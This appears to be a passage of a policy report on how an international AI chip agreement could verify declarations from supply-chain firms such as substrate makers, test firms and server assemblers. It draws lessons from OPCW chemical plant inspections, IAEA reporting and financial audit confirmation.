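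Record checks would help more, since they cover every site that files. Suppose the checks have an even chance of flagging the violator among 300 sites and wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest ones. Inspectors would visit about 15 honest sites because of false alarms and could still visit the violator if the checks flagged it. If the checks missed it, inspectors could use their five remaining visits on randomly chosen sites. The overall chance of reaching the violator would be about 51 percent, more than seven times the chance from random visits alone.

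However, false alarms grow with the number of sites. At the same 5 percent rate, 1,645 sites would produce more than 80 a year. The verifying body would have to settle most of them by correspondence or raise the threshold for an alarm and be more likely to miss a real violation. This is a good reason to keep sites with no AI-related work off the list.

#### What happened with chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how this works with thousands of sites. Its category of "other chemical production facilities" covers plants that might be able to make the listed chemicals but do not. A site qualifies if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of certain unlisted organic chemicals. The threshold is 30 tonnes for those that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in nerve and blister agents.

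Tucker reports in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* that 77 states had declared 5,225 of these sites by November 2006. Only about 10 to 15 percent had equipment flexible enough to make chemical weapons or their ingredients. The definition therefore covered many sites of little interest, as would a rule that every chip test plant must declare.

At the end of 2024, 80 states had declared 4,617 sites, of which 4,441 were subject to inspection. Inspectors visited them much less often than sites that handle the listed chemicals, according to the OPCW.

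| Type of site | Subject to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share inspected | Inspector-days per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| Other facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 8 |

At the 2024 rate, inspectors would need 32 years to visit each of the other facilities once. The OPCW has still inspected the most sensitive sites fairly often, so a long list does not have to weaken inspections everywhere. But the visits to other facilities, though brief, took 1,141 inspector-days, about half of the industry total.

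Inspections do not automatically increase with the number of sites. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Its head warned in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that rising travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries may prevent it from completing the 2026 plan. Late payments by member states had also forced it to take €3 million from its reserves in 2025. The UK government (2026) supports a return to 241 inspections.

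Inspection would be much easier under an AI agreement with a threshold. At just over eight inspector-days per visit, visiting all 83 to 175 outer sites once a year would take between 690 and 1,460 inspector-days. The OPCW spent 2,223 on industry inspections in 2024. Visits to server factories might take longer if inspectors had to switch on racks and read the chips' numbers, but a body about the size of the OPCW could still manage annual visits. Annual visits to the whole trade would take 2.5 to 6 times the OPCW's total.

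#### Disputes over which plants to visit

Agreeing on how to choose sites by risk is harder than doing the calculation. The OPCW has used an interim method for "other chemical production facilities" since 2007 because member states have not agreed on a permanent one. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) explains the version that took effect in 2012. Each site gets a relevance score based on its size, its products, the number of plants on it and the time since its last inspection. The OPCW divides each state's uninspected sites into three groups by score and chooses most of the sites it inspects from the top group.

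The draw also has to spread inspections among countries. Half of each state's chance of selection depends on a geographical score, which is one plus half the square root of its number of sites. A state with 4 sites scores 2, while a state with 100 sites, 25 times as many, scores only 6.

Inspections favour high-risk sites less than the method's designers hoped. In 2011 the OPCW expected sites with the highest relevance scores to receive 54 percent of inspections. For 2022 they were allotted 40 percent of planned inspections, although they made up 22 percent of all sites, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). Each was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as a less relevant site. Within each of the three groups, the score made little difference, according to the same report.

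Governments have objected to being inspected more often than other governments. Some complained about repeat visits to the same plants, and in 2019 the OPCW changed its method for choosing plants to make such visits rarer. At a conference in 2003, Pakistan argued that more attention to relatively harmless chemicals should not come at the expense of the listed ones. Tucker writes that some developing countries opposed more inspections of other facilities because they would bear a larger share of the burden.

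The convention also limits each country to three inspections a year plus 5 percent of its Schedule 3 and other sites, up to a total of 20. When a state reaches its limit, the OPCW gives the remaining inspections to other states. This rule would suit AI hardware poorly, because the hardware is concentrated in a few places. A territory with 60 declared sites could receive only six visits a year, however suspicious its records looked. An AI agreement should exempt visits prompted by mismatched records from any such limit.

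It also could not count on special inspections to make up for a weak routine. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another party's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), no state has requested one, while the organisation has carried out 4,891 routine industry inspections. Governments seem far more willing to accept routine inspections than to accuse each other by name.

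### Reports without routine visits

The nuclear inspection system has a lighter arrangement. The Additional Protocol is a voluntary supplement to a state's inspection agreement with the IAEA, and more than 140 states have one in force. These states must report on companies that make certain nuclear equipment, even if the companies never handle uranium or plutonium.

The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, lists 15 activities in its first annex. They include making centrifuge rotor tubes, zirconium tubes for reactor fuel and very pure graphite. VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022) explains that states must report the scale of operations at each location. These reports are meant to give the IAEA a fuller picture of a country's nuclear activities and help it plan inspections.

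States update these reports once a year. The protocol bars the IAEA from verifying them "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors do not regularly visit a maker of rotor tubes. They can ask for access if something in a state's account does not make sense. They usually have to give at least 24 hours' notice, according to NTI (2021), and may then examine records, look around and take samples.

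Substrate and interposer makers could report regularly and receive a visit only when their figures disagreed with a packager's. This would suit them well because, like the makers of nuclear components, they supply something a violator needs but do not handle the finished product. The number of sites would then have little effect on the cost of inspections.

The nuclear reports are too vague to copy, though. "Scale of operations" can mean a factory's approximate annual output, which would not reveal 50,000 extra substrates or who bought them. The protocol's rules on exports are more useful. Every quarter, the exporting state reports the quantity, destination and date of each shipment of equipment on a separate list, and the importing state confirms the details only if the IAEA asks. An AI agreement could save effort in the same way for low-risk parts by having the supplier report every shipment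 and the buyer answer questions about a sample.

States' declarations are confidential, so there is no public count of the component makers that report. The system also gives the nuclear powers lighter duties. Britain's protocol, published by the UK government (2024), requires it to report these manufacturing activities only where they involve links with nuclear fuel work in a state without nuclear weapons. A similar exemption for leading AI powers would defeat the purpose of a chip agreement, since the United States and China would most need watching.

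### Customer orders, yields and other trade secrets

Chip companies guard their customers' names more closely than almost anything else in a declaration. The US government discovered this in September 2021, when the Department of Commerce asked the supply chain for data during a worldwide chip shortage that was forcing car factories to stop work. BIS's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* addressed chip designers, manufacturers, materials and equipment suppliers, and companies that use chips, in the United States and abroad.

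The questionnaire covered inventories, backlogs and delivery times. It also asked for each product's three largest customers and their share of sales, according to China Daily (2021), a Chinese state newspaper. A verifying body would want similar figures from a substrate maker or test firm.

Answering was voluntary, with a deadline of 8 November. A US Commerce Department spokesperson said Intel, Infineon, General Motors and SK Hynix had said they would be forthcoming, according to a Reuters report relayed by Just Auto. A US official warned that the government could use a defence production law to force companies to answer if necessary, according to BNN Bloomberg. More than 30 companies had replied by the deadline, and the department eventually received more than 150 responses, including answers from nearly every major chip producer.

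The response rate was high, but the answers left out much of what a cross-check needs. TSMC gave no information about individual customers. After consulting the department, Samsung withheld its customers' names because of its contracts. The Japan Times (2021) reported that South Korean companies negotiated over how much to submit and that local media expected them to comply only partially. The country's industry minister had indicated that they would probably provide minimal data, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Supplier TSMC Responds to US Request for Supply Chain Information*.

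Lawmakers and executives in Taiwan and South Korea resisted the request, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). In the United States, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) also objected, saying that companies often had a contractual duty to protect customers' identities and that production levels were proprietary. It also could not see how the answers would help the department deal with the shortage.

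The Commerce Department could still learn something from incomplete answers. It found that the median demand reported by chip buyers was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. A median can be useful even when a lot of information is missing. But a comparison of two companies' records fails if either one omits the other's name, so a verifying body could not accept such incomplete answers.

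A legal duty to declare would remove part of the problem, because confidentiality contracts usually allow disclosures that the law requires, but firms might still fear that a rival or a foreign government would see the data. The association's complaint that the purpose of the request is unclear is easier to answer, because the agreement could state which comparison each figure is for and drop any figure that has none.

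#### Keeping the records safe

The damage from a leak would grow faster than the number of declarants. A stolen return from one substrate maker would reveal how many units of certain parts it had sold. A thief with returns from every tier could follow an accelerator from the substrate order to the customer's data centre, and work out the designer's yields, stocks and launch plans.

Hackers would certainly try to steal the declared information. In about five months up to March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and stopped an advanced malware campaign of a kind that could have given attackers access to confidential information. Its record is still reassuring. According to Tucker, by 2007 it had processed vast amounts of companies' confidential information without any significant breach of its rules. But records of AI chip orders would probably tempt hackers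 more than most of what the OPCW holds.

Chemical inspectors can test a factory sample for listed chemicals without seeing the plant's other ingredients. Their software can compare the sample with a library of those chemicals and display only the matches. As Tucker notes, however, this also hides any dangerous chemical missing from the library.

Similar software could compare a packager's and a test firm's files and show inspectors only the accelerators that did not match. The two companies would need to trust the computer doing the comparison. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states verify together and that can run calculations on private data. It is meant for AI workloads, but comparing lists of serial numbers would be far simpler. Each company could also replace the numbers with codes made using a secret key. Codes made without a key would give little protection,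 because a thief could generate the code for every plausible serial number and look for matches.

To protect yields, the verifying body would have to restrict test firms' failure figures to a few staff. Even if the firms reported only total failures, a competitor with access to the totals could calculate the yield.

These protections would be expensive to build but cheap to extend, because a comparison system that works for 40 companies would also work for 70. Negotiating confidentiality terms with each new company would take longer, as the South Korean talks in 2021 suggest, and companies with little AI work would have the least reason to agree quickly.

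### More governments to persuade

Adding the first test firm in a new country requires the government's consent and usually a new law that lets officials demand records and lets inspectors enter private factories. Once a country has joined, adding another test firm there requires only a registration form.

Most core sites are in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and mainland China. The outer firms would make several other places much more important:

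- Malaysia, for test plants and server assembly
- Mexico and Thailand, for server assembly
- Singapore, for interposers
- the Philippines and Austria, for substrates
- the Netherlands, for some of Supermicro's assembly

If each of these seven governments had a 90 percent chance of ratifying on time, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all seven would do so would be 48 percent. An agreement that waited for every outer site could therefore be delayed for a long time by factories that handle a small part of the world's output. The Additional Protocol avoids this because each state adopts it separately, on top of an agreement that already works.

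After signing an agreement, countries still have to pass laws to carry it out. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. According to the OPCW, by the end of 2024, 128 of them had reported laws covering all the basic measures it requires, 36 had reported laws covering some, and 29 had not reported any. Many of those 29 have little chemical industry, so the gaps may matter less. But if Mexico or Malaysia lacked such a law under an AI hardware agreement, inspectors could not enter a working server factory there.

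Host governments would have different reasons to agree or refuse. Mexico gains jobs from assembling servers, but it neither designs the accelerators nor owns most of the data centres that receive them. Its officials might ask why they should pay for a system aimed at other countries' AI projects, much as Pakistan did over chemical plants. Tucker suggested winning over developing countries with funding for peaceful chemistry. The equivalent for AI hardware could be access to computing power, or a promise that the verifying body would pay for its own visits.

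The parties would also have some leverage over assembly countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans trade in Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals with states that have not joined. An AI agreement could likewise ban shipments of accelerators to factories in non-member states, and the assembly work would soon move elsewhere. That threat would not work against Japan, because Japanese companies make the substrates and film that everyone else needs. Japan would probably join anyway to have a say over its own memory and chip plants, but it could demand strong protection for Ibiden's and Ajinomoto's customer records.

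Taiwan poses a different problem. It is not a member of the United Nations, most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its signing a treaty as one. The IAEA has inspected Taiwan's nuclear sites for decades under agreements that also involve the United States, even though Taiwan is not a member of the agency. A chip agreement would need a similar arrangement, and if China were a party, it would have to accept that arrangement.

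But this difficulty would exist even if the agreement covered only core sites, since it could hardly leave out TSMC. Once TSMC's fabs were covered, adding Unimicron, KYEC and Quanta's Taiwanese factories would mean more sites and more confidential data but would raise no new question of recognition. The outer tiers would add political difficulty mainly in the smaller host countries.

Governments that are not ready to join could start by reporting voluntarily. Krawec describes a voluntary IAEA scheme in which states send more information than their agreements require, in some cases monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. Malaysia could let its test plants and server factories report shipments on that basis before it passed a law on inspections. The verifying body would receive the records early, but it would have no right to visit a factory if the figures did not match.

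## Ways to draw the line

An agreement could require full declarations from outer firms, none, or something in between. The table compares six designs. In all of them, core sites declare their capacity, output, stocks and shipments, and states keep a register of installed chips like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Design | Extra duty | Who bears it | Violations it helps catch | Main weakness |
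|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | None | Nobody beyond the core sites | Undeclared output and undeclared packaging lines, through HBM sales | Little information about accelerators after packaging |
| Core plus test | Regular counts of passes and failures, with identifiers | Test firms | The same, plus output hidden after an outside test | Packages that never reach an outside test firm |
| Core plus test and assembly | Regular lists of the accelerators in each server and its destination | Test firms, board and server assemblers | The same, plus diversion | Resale after delivery |
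| Every tier | Regular declarations | All outer firms | The same, with earlier warning of a packaging line | Mismatched records, trade secrets and slow consent |
| Records on request | Keeping specified records and producing them when asked | All outer firms | Any of these, once inspectors have a suspicion | No routine warning |
| Sampled confirmation | Naming every supplier and customer; answering direct questions | Core sites name them; outer firms answer | Undeclared output, and diversion at the first handover | False answers from firms under the same control |

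None of these designs would do much against a separate hidden supply chain.

### Adding one tier at a time

Declarations from core sites can already be checked against each other to some extent. Each accelerator design needs a fixed number of HBM stacks, and three companies make nearly all HBM. A B200 uses eight stacks, so a packager that hid 50,000 B200s would have received 400,000 more stacks than its declared output required, and the memory maker would have reported selling them. The packager could attribute some of the excess to failures. A failed B200 can waste eight good stacks, so 10,000 invented failures would explain 80,000 stacks. The operators of an undeclared packaging line would also need HBM, and a declared memory maker would have to name them as customers or lie.

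Several proposals put the main check at the fab. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) would count AI chips on the production lines of advanced fabs, then record each change of custody until the final owner appears in a directory. At the time, fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would add a registry of fabs and random visits to check that they were not making unregistered AI chips.

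Under a core-only agreement, inspectors could compare a packager's shipments with the register of installed chips. They might discover that 1,000 accelerators had never reached a data centre, but they wouldn't know whether the accelerators had disappeared from a test floor, a board factory or a warehouse.

Adding only test firms would be a poor compromise, because the next factory would not have to report what it received. Adding them makes more sense if board and server assemblers are added at the same time, as in Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues.

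Article VI also requires monitoring of a plant to continue until officials have overseen its decommissioning or conversion. That suits a fab, which takes years to build and may keep its machines for decades. A server factory can open or close an accelerator line within months, so a final return and a count of the remaining accelerators should be enough.

Full coverage has some support in the literature, though no proposal spells it out for substrates. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* outlines, but does not recommend, a scheme in which inspectors monitor purchases at certain upstream suppliers. The most centralised suppliers might also have cameras and guarded gates. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking everything from raw materials to clean-room components, but doubt that the raw materials are specific enough to AI. ABF has this problem. A sensible version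 of full coverage would therefore collect part-by-part reports from substrate and interposer makers, but only customer lists from film makers.

### Records that firms produce only when asked

A lighter duty would require outer firms to keep certain records and hand them over on request. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers this for AI research organisations and expects it to be easier to introduce and more acceptable than stationing auditors inside them, but to provide weaker evidence. It might work better for chips than for research, because a shipment also leaves a record at another company, while an experiment may leave none outside the laboratory.

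The agreement would have to specify which records firms must keep. According to Avellar, the general record-keeping requirements in American export rules do not include inventory logs. Officials can look up what an exporter has shipped to a site over time, but may have no current list of what should be there. Data centres with "validated end user" status do have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

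Each group of outer firms could keep records of the same items that a full declaration would contain. They should keep them for at least as long as the accelerators are likely to stay in use, which Scher and colleagues put at a few years.

Records that nobody inspects for two years are easy to alter. For research code, Scher suggests a digitally signed ledger that auditors can examine later. A chip company could do something similar by reducing each month's files to a short code, called a hash, and sending only the code to the verifying body. If anyone later changed a figure, the files would no longer produce the same code. Adding secret random data to the files first would prevent outsiders from guessing the contents. The method would not detect a figure that was false from the start.

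The larger weakness of a duty to produce records on request is that it depends on inspectors asking. A substrate maker that sold 50,000 extra units to a packager might answer every question honestly, but inspectors would learn of the sale only if they thought to ask about it. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that chain-of-custody systems could become symbolic without routine and credible verification.

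### How auditors confirm a company's accounts

Financial auditors use a method called external confirmation, which falls between requiring regular reports and waiting for suspicion. If a company claims to have $10 million in a bank account, the auditor asks the bank directly rather than relying only on the company's books, because managers who want to exaggerate its wealth may control them.

The American rules are in *AS 2310* (2023), issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of listed companies. The auditor selects the items to check, sends each request directly to the outside party and receives the reply directly. If the reply differs from the company's figures, the auditor must investigate whether the accounts are wrong. XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505* (2011), New Zealand's edition of the international standard, sets out much the same procedure.

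For chips, a packaging plant would list in its return the supplier or recipient of every shipment. The verifying body would choose some of those firms at random and ask them about their dealings with the plant. A substrate maker would not file regular returns, but it would have to answer any questions within a few days.

The wording of inspectors' questions to a substrate maker matters a great deal, because asking it to confirm deliveries sampled from a packager's list cannot reveal shipments the packager left out. Suppose a packager received 1,070,000 substrates from one maker but reported only 1,020,000. If inspectors asked the maker about a listed delivery of 40,000, the maker could truthfully confirm it, and the unreported 50,000 would stay hidden.

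Auditors can avoid part of this problem with a blank form, which asks the outside party to fill in the amount. The PCAOB notes that this may give more reliable evidence, but fewer people may reply because it takes more effort. Inspectors should ask the substrate maker for everything it shipped to the plant during the quarter. They should also question some makers that the plant did not name, since a dishonest packager would leave a secret supplier off its list. Ajinomoto's customer list would help them find those makers.

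A small sample can be effective if it changes often. Suppose a plant names 12 suppliers and customers, and inspectors question four of them at random each quarter. If the plant is misreporting its dealings with one of the 12, the inspectors have a one-in-three chance of catching it in any quarter and an 80 percent chance over a year (1 − (2/3)⁴), provided the misreporting continues and the firm answers honestly. Checking 40 core sites this way would take 640 requests a year, compared with 3,000 comparisons in the earlier example of 150 sites that report all their trade.

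Avellar describes a related check for exports, in which reviewers trace a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. Avellar says tracing every chip this way would not be feasible, and rates even the sampled version as low in effectiveness because companies can forge documents. Asking the other company directly makes forgery harder, because the forger no longer chooses what the inspector sees.

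### When confirmation fails

A reply is useful only if the person giving it knows the facts and has no strong reason to lie. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the outside party's motives and possible bias before choosing whom to ask. A substrate maker owned by the packager would be a poor choice, and an independent one that depends on the packager for a third of its sales might be too. Within a company, inspectors should ask the people who run the warehouse or production records rather than the sales team, since prosecutors in the Taiwan server case accused sales managers.

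Auditors also have to prevent anyone from intercepting the request or changing the reply. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, the PCAOB rewrote its standard partly because inspectors kept finding problems with confirmations. The PCAOB had also brought enforcement cases against auditors who failed to keep control of the process. The rules now bar an auditor from using an intermediary if the audited company can override the intermediary's safeguards.

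That rule is awkward for a treaty because governments often pass declarations between companies and an international body, and a government suspected of cheating could change the answers on the way. The verifying body would have to write to the companies directly, send the government a copy, and check who was replying. In the Supermicro case, according to Avellar, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

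When a firm doesn't reply, an auditor looks for other evidence, such as later payments or shipping documents. XRB says that an unexpectedly high or low number of replies can also be a sign of fraud. Inspectors should be especially wary of "negative" confirmations, in which the outside party replies only if it disagrees, because silence might mean either that the figures are right or that nobody opened the letter.

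Inspectors with direct access to a supplier's order system could avoid waiting for a reply. Under the British version of the international standard, published by the FRC, the country's audit regulator, confirmation may include auditors directly accessing information electronically. A read-only account would let inspectors check a shipment in minutes, though a chip company would probably want to restrict it to the sampled customer's records.

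Even an honest confirmation proves only that a transaction took place. If a server assembler confirms that it received 8,000 accelerators and a thief removes 500 the next day, the confirmation is still correct. If the packager and the assembler collude, their answers to inspectors could match perfectly.

### The arguments for a wide regime

A wide regime could give earlier warning of new capacity. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's governing council limit annual chip production, so that no state could build up excess capacity and then leave. The draft doesn't connect this limit to substrates, but substrate orders could be an early sign that production will grow. Chip buyers pay deposits for substrate capacity years in advance, and GlobalFoundries signed its interposer deal more than a year before it expected volume production. A verifying body that received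 only packaging reports might not learn of an expansion until the new line was nearly ready.

Another argument is that several imperfect checks can make up for each other's weaknesses. Harack and colleagues argue this for AI verification in general and list parallel verification among their best practices. They do not specifically call for declarations from substrate makers or server assemblers. But a substrate count and an HBM count are useful together because a packager would need two separate suppliers to support the same lie.

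Concentration makes core sites easy to monitor, but it also leaves few independent companies whose records could confirm a declaration, a point that advocates of narrow regimes tend to leave out. TSMC makes most of the advanced logic dies and also packages them, so the HBM maker may be the only other core company with a record of the same accelerators. Samsung can make the logic die and the HBM and also do the packaging. If it did all three for one accelerator and filed a false declaration, inspectors would have no other core company to ask. An unrelated substrate maker such as Ibiden could provide evidence, but evidence from Samsung's affiliate Samsung Electro-Mechanics would be less convincing.

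### The arguments for a narrow regime

The best reason to start with only a few companies is speed. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes starting a chip registry with reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield contrasts the chip industry, where a single company controls many of the steps, with the nuclear trade, where 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of dual-use equipment that suppliers control. The six companies could probably agree on a reporting form long before Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia pass inspection laws.

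Belfield's starting list is narrow in a different way from a core-only agreement. It has no separate memory maker, test firm or server assembler, but it includes several of the largest chip buyers. Random audits would come later and extend from fabs to data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten also base their case on concentration, but they would follow each chip to installation, so they support a short list of producers rather than core sites alone.

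Ansari warns that chipmaking will become less concentrated, which adds some urgency. If negotiators spend five years dealing with every outer firm, the agreement might begin after much of the advantage of concentration has gone. A narrow regime would also become less adequate over time, because more packagers and memory makers would enter the business.

Secrecy is another reason to limit what companies must declare. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off in which governments believe the openness needed to prove compliance makes them less secure. They write mainly about AI facilities, but military chip orders raise a similar concern. If a substrate maker reported every part number, foreign officials could learn about an unannounced defence processor that had nothing to do with training AI.

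A short list would also take less of inspectors' time. Avellar prefers checks that rely on private companies because the US export agency has a small budget and outdated technology. Inspectors who visit the same 40 plants would also learn what normal scrap looks like at each one, so they would spot a falsely reported failure more easily than inspectors who spread their visits over hundreds of factories. The published proposals do not develop this point.

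The central disagreement is over how many missing accelerators matter. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs a great many chips. That is reasonable if the agreement aims to stop only the largest runs. But in less than twelve days, 1,000 H100s could exceed the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A few random audits could easily miss the loss of that many chips, so a stricter training limit strengthens the case for declarations from test firms and server assemblers.

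### An allied supply chain and a Chinese one

The same design can work very differently depending on who has authority over the companies. One accelerator might combine a logic die from Taiwan, HBM from South Korea and a substrate from Japan, and be installed in a server at a factory in Mexico. Another might have its designer, fab, memory maker, packager, substrate maker and server assembler all in mainland China. The second case is a simplified version of where China's domestic chain may be heading, since that chain still depends on some foreign supplies.

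| Design | Chain across allied countries | Largely domestic Chinese chain |
|---|---|---|
| Core only | HBM sales provide a foreign check on packaging | One state has authority over both records |
| Core plus test | Some help where an outside firm does the testing | One more record that the state could alter |
| Core plus test and assembly | Strong against smugglers | Reveals private theft, but not diversion that the state orders |
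| Every tier | Strong, but with much repeated evidence | Foreign suppliers help; domestic ones add little |
| Records on request | Useful for settling a dispute | The state could prepare a false set |
| Sampled confirmation | Strong if questions go directly to firms | Useful mainly for foreign suppliers |

In the allied chain, sampled confirmation could replace most regular returns from substrate and interposer makers, since many of them answer to a different government than the packager does. Private smuggling after packaging is the more likely danger, so regular lists from server assemblers are more valuable than frequent reports from substrate makers.

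Chinese officials might not accept that these records are independent. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have close security ties with the United States, and Beijing could suspect them of helping to conceal an American project. The number of companies and governments involved would still make a secret harder to keep, but the agreement might have to let Chinese inspectors join the visits and choose some of the firms to question.

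Adding domestic declarants in the Chinese chain has limited value, because the government could order every tier to leave the same accelerators out of its declarations. More people would have to know about the order, which would make a leak more likely, but inspectors couldn't count on one.

Foreign suppliers and parent companies offer a better check while they remain involved. As Chinese companies replace them, the verifying body would have to rely more on what its own inspectors could count.

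One method comes from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which allowed inspections of certain former missile plants for 13 years. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could monitor the gates continuously and weigh, or in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Accelerators are harder to monitor because one fits in a hand. Inspectors at a packaging plant would have to search vans as well as lorries, open boxes and read a sample of identifiers.

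A rule that singled out China would be hard to negotiate. The agreement could instead require more physical inspection wherever one government has authority over both sides of a cross-check. This requirement could eventually apply to an American supply chain too, with logic from Intel, memory from Micron, interposers from GlobalFoundries and racks from Foxconn's factory in Houston.

### When to widen the duty

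An agreement could start with a narrow duty and widen it if evidence showed it was not enough. Harack and colleagues include gradual implementation among their best practices. But unless the agreement defined in advance what would trigger an expansion, every proposal to expand the duty would start a new political argument.

| Trigger | Extra duty |
|---|---|
| A packager has an unexplained difference above the alarm level in two consecutive quarters | Its substrate and interposer suppliers report every shipment to it |
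| Inspectors find evidence of packaging outside declared plants | All substrate and interposer makers report relevant parts and customers |
| A firm refuses to answer, or its answers repeatedly conflict with a core site's return | The firm files regular declarations |
| Accelerators disappear after delivery to a reseller | The reseller reports every transfer |
| A packager starts testing its own accelerators or buying substrates from an affiliate | Inspectors make more physical counts, and question other suppliers |

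Requiring alarms in two consecutive quarters before widening the duty would prevent many unnecessary expansions. With 40 core sites and a 5 percent false-alarm rate per quarter, there would be about eight false alarms a year. If errors in different quarters were unrelated, two in a row at the same plant would happen only about 0.4 times a year across all 40 sites. A plant that used the wrong scrap rate every quarter could still cause repeated alarms, so inspectors should check its measurements first.

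Evidence of an undeclared packaging line, such as an accelerator that no declared plant made or an HBM shipment to an unknown buyer, calls for a faster and broader response. Inspectors wouldn't yet know which substrate maker supplied the line, so they would need recent sales records from every maker of suitable substrates, not just from the known suppliers of one plant.

A duty to keep records from the first day would make this possible. Without them, a state could buy substrates before the expansion and inspectors would have no record of where they went. Scher and colleagues recognise a similar danger in bringing existing data centres under monitoring in stages, because a slower start gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

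How the duty can be widened also matters. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can propose changes to definitions and monitoring rules, but each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would have a veto. The head of the technical body could make some urgent changes for 30 days without approval, but only to training limits, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, not to the list of production facilities.

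If expanding the declarations required a new vote, a state under suspicion could block declarations from its own substrate makers. To prevent this, the parties could write the triggers into the agreement and make the expansion automatic. The extra reporting duty could end after four quarters without an unexplained difference. Companies would be more likely to accept the duty if they knew what would end it, and the verifying body could stop collecting reports once it had settled the problem.
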